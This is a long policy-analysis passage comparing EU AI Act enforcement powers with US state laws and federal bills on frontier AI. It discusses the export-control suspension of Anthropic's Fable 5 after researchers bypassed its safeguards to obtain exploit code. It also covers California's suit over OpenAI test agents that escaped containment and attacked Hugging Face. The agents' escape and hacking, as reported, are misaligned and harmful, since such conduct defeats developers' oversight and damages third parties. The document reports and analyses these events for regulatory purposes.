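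In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must have initial evidence of an infringement and see a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This standard is far lower than the direct proof of a leak that some officials thought they needed before closing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. But a company might challenge the power in court, because it appears in the Commission's implementing rules and not in the Act's own list of measures.

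Fines are the last and slowest step. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, and the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can see the documents behind the findings and appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period restarts at each formal step, such as a request for information, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

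None of these articles gives the Commission power over individuals. Shareholders pay any fine. The Commission cannot assess whether a chief executive is fit for the job or bar one from the industry, as British financial regulators did with Jes Staley.

### Entering premises and questioning staff

Articles 88 to 94 do not let the Commission enter a model provider's offices or interview its staff. A 2026 amendment to the Act narrowed this gap only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, the AI Office can now inspect premises and conduct interviews when it investigates a system it supervises. It supervises systems that developers build on their own models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. An inspector investigating ChatGPT at OpenAI's offices would probably learn a good deal about the model too, but OpenAI could object if the ChatGPT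 investigation were only a pretext.

The Commission has broader powers over online platforms. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. In January 2026, the Commission used that law to investigate X over sexually explicit images connected with its Grok tool, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

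| Power | AI Act: providers of models | Digital Services Act: very large platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the technology | Yes, including code and weights | Yes, including data and algorithms |
| Interview people | No | Yes, if they consent |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, and officials can ask staff for explanations there |
| Order interim measures | Yes, under the implementing rules | Yes |
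| Make commitments binding | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Daily penalty for continued refusal | None in the 2024 text | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The lack of interviews matters most when a company's leaders conceal things. Volkswagen's deception began to collapse when an employee ignored his script at a meeting with Californian officials. The Commission will mostly receive written answers that the company's lawyers have checked, and it will hear from an employee who disagrees with those answers only if that employee comes forward.

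Even the Digital Services Act would not let European officials search OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They can enter offices inside the EU, but much of the evidence about how OpenAI trains its models is presumably in California. The right to examine a model remotely is therefore more useful to the Commission than a right to enter buildings would be.

### Models trained abroad and models kept inside the company

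A developer cannot avoid the Act by training its models outside Europe. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The Act applies much less clearly to internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model inside the company. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

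The European Commission explains in its guidance that companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission should hear about many of them before release. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also covers risks that arise from a model's development.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which made it a practical question whether the AI Act covers models still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on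 the market, so the companies may well contest the Commission's reading in court.

The official's interpretation is sensible, but it applies the law only after containment has failed, so the Commission could not require a more secure test environment beforehand. A company that kept a model contained and never sold it in Europe might not come under the Act. A leader who wanted to use a powerful model privately would therefore have a good reason to keep it off the European market.

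### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post on the weekend of 29 August by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent the requests, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026), which doesn't say when they were sent.

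Commentators also disagree about whether companies had to answer. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described them the same way, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but can be fined for a misleading answer. The amended AI Act applies the same rule to AI systems. But Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, has no voluntary version. Under the text published by the Commission, the provider "shall supply the information requested". The requests were therefore binding, and Regnier's description is best understood as a reassurance that the Commission had not accused anyone.

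More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not name them but said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered security, independent evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks.

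OpenAI and Anthropic had been more forthcoming. Officials said both companies told the Commission about their hacking incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By September the Commission's tone was sharper, and a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing models.

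Virkkunen called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. That month the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, including whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. Punto Informatico described this as the start of an investigation. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that both companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

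On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company had received a penalty.

By then, nearly five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. The FAA limited Boeing's production within three weeks of an accident, but the Commission needs at least initial evidence of an infringement, and the Act may not have covered these tests.

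### The largest possible fine

Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether the provider breaches a main duty, ignores an information request, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a maximum of 1 per cent for refusing information or access, but that figure seems to come from a different article, on misleading the authorities about AI systems.

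If T is the preceding year's turnover, the ceiling is

F = 3% × T or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, and is meant to keep the maximum fine for small firms from being too low. But a company can have a lot of money and little turnover. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If a company in that position released a model in the EU and broke the Act, the maximum fine would be about half a per cent of the money it had raised.

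Lawfare estimates that the 3 per cent ceiling on fines would be more than €9 billion for an established company such as Alphabet, Google's owner. The ceiling is much weaker for a developer whose revenue multiplies within a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to figures its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published in January 2026.

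Suppose the Commission had been able to fine OpenAI at the end of 2025. The ceiling would have depended on turnover in 2024. Taking $6 billion for that year, which is generous because annualised figures run ahead of actual sales in a growing company, gives

3% × $6 billion = $180 million.

By then OpenAI was earning about $55 million a day, so the largest possible fine was a little over three days' revenue. A ceiling based on current revenue would have been $600 million. If a company's revenue grows by a factor of g in a year, a ceiling of 3 per cent of last year's turnover is 3/g per cent of this year's. OpenAI's revenue had more than tripled, so the ceiling was 0.9 per cent of its current revenue.

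This makes a large difference to deterrence, which depends on the size of the fine as well as the chance of paying it. Suppose OpenAI could release a model a month early by skipping a required evaluation, and so raise that month's revenue by 10 per cent, or about $167 million. Ignoring extra costs, a $180 million fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 93 per cent. With a ceiling of $600 million, a 28 per cent chance would be enough. Both figures assume the Commission imposes the maximum, although it has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

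The lag shrinks if the case takes a long time. EU competition law bases the maximum fine on turnover in the year before the decision, and the Commission would probably read the AI Act the same way. The maximum fine in 2028 for a violation in 2026 would then depend on turnover in 2027. A slow investigation of a growing company therefore raises the maximum fine, but the company keeps what it gained from the violation in the meantime. An executive who wanted to win a race in 2026 may also no longer care about a fine by 2028.

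Losing access to the European market would hurt OpenAI more than a fine. If Europe provided a fifth of the company's revenue at the end of 2025, a one-month suspension would have cost it about $333 million in sales, nearly twice the maximum fine. The losses would also have continued until the Commission was satisfied, just as the cap on Wells Fargo's growth stayed in place until its regulator was satisfied. The Commission would have to accept that European customers would lose the product too, and that some would complain loudly.

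### Dialogue or early enforcement

The Commission's guidance treats technical discussions with providers as the normal way to improve their practices, with formal powers in reserve. Shortly before enforcement began, an official promised a "constructive dialogue", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

In a letter that summer, research and civil-society groups urged the Commission's leaders to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, argued that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and to examine biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a visible accident. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology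 companies, complained that Europe had responded to the attack on Hugging Face with "silence".

Dialogue has had some success. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents to the Commission before facing its enforcement powers, and most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the Act's duties. Dialogue also suits the AI Office's small staff, which numbered 145 in July 2026, including 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

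Talks are less effective with companies that avoid them. The copyright questions in August went to companies that had not taken part in the talks. Meta has refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, so neither company has broken the law by refusing, but the Commission has to find another way to learn how they meet their duties.

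Relying on talks is also risky when a company's leaders may be dishonest, because the fines for misleading information are tied to formal requests under Article 91. A false statement in an informal conversation probably carries no fine of its own. The AI Office would lose little by putting its most important questions in formal written requests while the talks continue. This would give honest companies some extra paperwork, but it would force a dishonest one to either tell the truth or create evidence against itself.

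Touzet's advice to concentrate on a few developers also seems right. Thirty-eight safety specialists cannot examine more than 30 companies in depth, but they could probably examine the four or five that matter most. If the Commission rushed out a weak decision about the summer's incidents and lost in court, though, the ruling might establish that internal testing lies outside the Act, which would make later cases harder.

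### Pressure from Washington

American companies are the most likely to face the first fines, and the US government treats European fines on American technology companies as an attack. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for large platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions further.

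The US government has already moved from criticism to threats and a visa ban. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States. Officials considering a fine now have to wonder whether they could be barred too.

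Trump can dismiss the heads of most American regulators but not European officials. However, the AI Office isn't independent either, because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. A tariff on European cars or wine can therefore give the Commission a reason to go easy on an AI company. In September 2025 the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up a fine on Google's advertising business because of tariff talks with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response.

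The fines on Google show that the Commission does not always give way. After the July fine, Google changed how it presents search results in Europe, according to etailment. An independent AI agency would have less reason to think about car exports, but it would have less power to resist the US government than the Commission, which can respond to US tariffs with its own.

Pressure on the Commission is harder to detect before it opens a case. The Commission may have spent the autumn of 2026 studying the companies' answers or waiting for a better moment in its relations with Washington, and outsiders would have seen the same delay either way. A published deadline for deciding whether to open proceedings after a company answers would make such a delay easier to challenge.

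## American laws and bills: who may stop a model

Congress has given no American official an express power like the European Commission's to take an AI model off the market. Three states have laws on frontier developers, and members of Congress have proposed several federal ones. When American officials forced a frontier model offline in June 2026, they used export controls, which are usually meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries.

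### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The largest developers also send that office summaries of the risks from internal deployment. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under these rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which was less than half an hour's revenue for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

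New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the law.

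Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that all three laws share a core requirement that developers adopt and publish safety plans. That core includes neither an inspection right nor a power to halt a model. An auditor in Illinois may find that a company ignored its plan, but someone else has to act on the finding.

Two other California measures concern the private bodies that check AI systems. SB 813, introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, proposed a voluntary scheme in which state-approved private organisations would certify models. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm, but would lose their certificates if they failed to meet the requirements. AB 1405, introduced by state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. As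 introduced, neither measure would have let an official inspect a developer or stop a release.

California's attorney general can still demand documents under his general powers of investigation. He might also ask a court for an injunction under the state's law on unfair business practices. But he would have to persuade a judge that a general law on business conduct justifies stopping a particular model, and SB 53 sets no standard for deciding that.

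### What the federal bills would allow

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the earliest of the main federal bills in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Act would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Officials could demand a model's code and weights. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer could not deploy a model without complying. Complying would mean taking part in the evaluation and handing over what officials asked for, but the 2025 text does not require the model to pass. The department would later propose a permanent system of oversight, which could include that requirement.

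Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would also require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. A new AI Risk Board would design the tests that decide which models the law covers. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the developer would not need approval and could ignore any advice it received. It could release the model on day 22 even if the agency had not finished its tests. A developer that withheld access would get a warning and seven days to comply, then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

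The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill introduced on 23 July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A developer that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor to check its compliance each year. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards were good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

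Both outsiders could see records, question staff and examine systems. Officials would mostly read the resulting reports, although the Commerce Department could order a new assessment at any time. A company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond to recommendations. The bill sets penalties for denying access or failing to report, but none for rejecting a recommendation. The department must write rules on when corrective action is compulsory, which might let it close that gap, but the clause requiring those rules may apply only to the verifiers.

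The bill also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model. To register, a company files its address, owners and contacts, and pays a fee. Unlike with a licence, nobody judges whether the company deserves approval. The penalty for operating without registration is $10,000 a day.

A separate part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal deployment after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon, certain autonomous crimes or a model evading control.

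Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew the final order. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day and would be a crime if wilful. An order would also bind the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly helped it continue the suspended work. For example, Microsoft could not have hired OpenAI's staff to continue work on a suspended model.

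Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a similar threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, only a federal judge in Washington could halt the model, and only at the Commerce Department's request.

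A judge with life tenure is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, so giving the decision to a judge protects companies from an administration that wants to punish them. But an administration can still shield a company it favors, because the judge cannot act until the department asks. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same weakness, because only the Secretary can use it.

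Other members of Congress want to go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Representative Lieu's office, puts the maximum penalty for defying such an order at $20 million a day. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new safety agency. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would make it a crime for a company's employees to deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

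### A broken safety plan and no imminent harm

Suppose a very large developer has promised in its published plan to test each new model's hacking abilities before using the model internally. The chief executive orders staff to skip the test, and the company uses the model for 60 days. Nothing goes wrong, and nobody can show that a catastrophe is near.

In California the company has broken SB 53, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the violation. New York's law would lead to a similar result once it is in force. In Illinois the yearly auditor ought to notice, though perhaps months later. The federal proposals would give very different results:

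| Proposal | Has the company broken the law? | Could anyone stop it from using the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not by skipping its own test | Only if it released the model without taking part in the federal evaluation |
| Warner's bill | No, because it has not released the model | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Not by emergency order, but a court could order it to follow its plan |
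| AI Kill Switch Act | Not by skipping its own test | Not before a catastrophic incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Perhaps, because developers must test for serious risks | No, because no near-term catastrophe is in sight |

Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so the maximum penalty after 60 days would be

60 × $1 million = $60 million.

That is much more than California could collect, but at $1 million a day it is under 2 per cent of OpenAI's daily revenue at the end of 2025, and a chief executive racing a rival might gladly pay it. The injunction matters more, because if the plan forbids internal deployment before the test, an order to follow the plan amounts to an order to stop using the model. The government would have to prove that the company broke a written promise, which is much easier than proving that disaster is imminent.

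The difficulty is that the company writes its own plan and could change it to drop the test. It would then have 30 days to publish a justification. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for plans, so the outcome would depend heavily on how specific those requirements were. A requirement to "assess cyber risks appropriately" would leave a court with little to enforce. The company might also hide what it had done, and the bill forbids false statements in its reports on new models only if the company makes them knowingly. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must give accurate information whether or not anyone can prove intent.

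Some senators favour a general duty of care, with government auditors to check that developers meet it. A company that wrote a weak plan could breach this duty even if it followed the plan perfectly. But a court would have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and the leading companies disagree about that. Whether anyone could stop the model would depend on the remedies Congress attached to the duty.

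In the same example, if the administration preferred not to act, state attorneys general who had opted into the FRONTIER Act's reporting system could sue for the penalty and the injunction. If the US attorney general then filed a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to the company could therefore sue it, settle cheaply and perhaps end the state's case as well.

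A company with no product to sell, like Safe Superintelligence in 2025, would escape most of these duties. It would not need a safety plan under the FRONTIER Act, however much it spent. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's published framework covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their research spending exceeds $1 billion. Including spending is safer, because a leader who wanted a powerful model for private use would have no reason to sell anything.

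### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The same underlying model powered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. That Friday at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

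A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, but Anthropic's statement does not confirm this.

The legal authority is less certain, because the government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. If the Act was the basis, Anthropic would have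 had little chance in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review.

By Anthropic's account, the cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic did not say who had told the government about the report.

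Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. The company had a strong interest in this result, because it wanted its product back. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders could not weigh these claims against the government's reasoning, because the government had not made any public.

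On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, notice of serious attempts to bypass safeguards, and computing power for testing. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the government had required any of this.

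Critics called the arrangement licensing without published rules, and it did lack published rules. When the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth, it published an order listing what the bank had to do and how the cap would end. Anthropic received a letter that did not explain the problem, and other developers could not learn from it what would get their own models suspended. Just Security noted that this left the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

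The effect can also fairly be called "licensing", with some qualifications. The government did not require approval before Fable's release, and its order formally did not restrict American users. But Anthropic could not offer the models to foreigners again without official consent, and Mythos returned only to organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI went through something closer to prior approval that month. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first limited it to vetted partners. This was a request, not an order, but OpenAI might have seen little difference after Fable's shutdown.

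This came soon after President Trump signed an order on 2 June setting up a voluntary system, which invited developers to submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch. Just Security also reported speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. No public evidence settles whether they were, but an unexplained order against one company invites that suspicion.

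The episode does show that American officials can take a frontier model offline within hours. But export controls are a poor tool for enforcing safety duties, because they concern which people and countries receive a technology. An American chief executive who used a dangerous model privately, with American staff on American computers, might not violate an order like the one Anthropic received.

### Should developers need a licence?

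Prior licensing is most attractive where harm would be irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or thieves have copied them, no order can recover them. A regulator that can act only after release may therefore be too late. Waiting until after internal deployment may also be too late if the model escapes or the developer's leaders use it to seize power.

A licence also shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, officials hesitated to order a shutdown because some believed they needed direct proof of a leak. An official who must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before stopping an AI model would have even more difficulty, since researchers often cannot agree on what a model might do. Under a licensing system, the company in the example would have broken a condition of its licence by skipping its test. The regulator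 could then forbid internal deployment until the company completed the test, without having to predict a disaster.

Critics of licensing worry about delay. If a model leads the market for four months before a better one replaces it, a 21-day wait takes up about a sixth of that time. Security teams that want to use the model to repair software would have to wait too. The regulator might also set a standard that no developer can meet. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and that recalling models over one narrow bypass would therefore essentially halt new releases across the industry.

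This is a good argument against the standard that the government seemed to apply to Fable, but a weaker one against licensing itself, because a regulator could grade problems by severity. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting such a scale for bypasses. The scale would rate each bypass by how much new capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. With a published scale, Anthropic would have known in advance whether the Amazon report justified a recall.

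Another objection is that licensing protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff and have years to get to know the regulator. The federal bills try to limit this by covering only the biggest spenders. A start-up that has spent less than $1 billion on AI would need no safety plan under the FRONTIER Act. But large developers could still shape the standards that later entrants must meet. Anthropic has written a bill, and leading AI companies have proposed an industry-run regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can expel firms and bar individuals, and a government agency supervises it. Without similar supervision, an AI equivalent would let the incumbents decide who may compete with them.

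The danger of arbitrary power is the most serious of these objections in the United States. An official who can withhold a licence can use that power to punish a company that criticises the president or reward one that supports him. The danger has grown since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president can now dismiss most regulators who refuse to use their power this way.

But the lack of a licensing law did not prevent the Fable suspension. Officials instead used export controls, an older power with fewer safeguards. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The FRONTIER Act would be a clear improvement because it provides for written findings, time limits and court review. Trahan's office describes the Act's emergency power as the only way any federal official could restrict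 a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration might avoid the Act's limits by calling its concern national security and using export controls again.

The bills also provide few sanctions between a fine of $1 million a day and an emergency shutdown. They lack most of the middle layers of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on internal deployment until the company repairs its safety procedures. Licensing the company, without approving each model separately, would be a sensible way to add those layers, because a regulator could withhold a license from a company that broke its promises.

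### Preemption and the new Congress

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill that would have blocked for three years any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI replied that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

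The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, has a narrower clause that would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would keep their general laws, and their attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. In the example of the skipped test, California's attorney general would gain from the change, because he could seek $1 million a day and an injunction. But if a new danger emerged, California could no longer pass a stricter law on those subjects and would depend on Congress to do so.

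In November Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, according to a summary she released on the 19th, the new version would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues add that it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build its next models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month, so the revised emergency power could differ from the one in July's bill.

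A federal minimum would let states experiment, but someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. For example, a state might require faster incident reports but weaker audits than federal law does. Companies would probably take that dispute to court, and could argue in the meantime that the state law was void.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some of them. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one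 in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company. So the threat of a federal override can change a state's law even if the legal theory behind it is wrong.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if everyone voted. Any law will probably need either the president's signature or more Republican support than any AI safety bill has yet had.

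*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Until Congress passes a bill, state attorneys general can fine a developer that ignores its safety plan, while the federal government's quickest way to stop a model remains an export control letter, which it need not publish.

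## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a state court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Without a right to inspect or a licence to suspend, he relied on two laws much older than frontier AI, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air.

### The attack on Hugging Face

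In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), OpenAI has described the models involved only as a combination of GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model.

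The attack lasted about two and a half days. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the state's complaint as reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an article labelled "AI-assisted". OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

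The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. Bonta thinks this understates the company's responsibility. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

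Both accounts could be true, since a company can have good reason to expect an accident it did not intend. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but did not call for a halt. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of an escape for weeks. OpenAI says it realised that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A regulator that relied on OpenAI to report its incidents would have had to wait at least as long.

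### From the subpoena to the complaint

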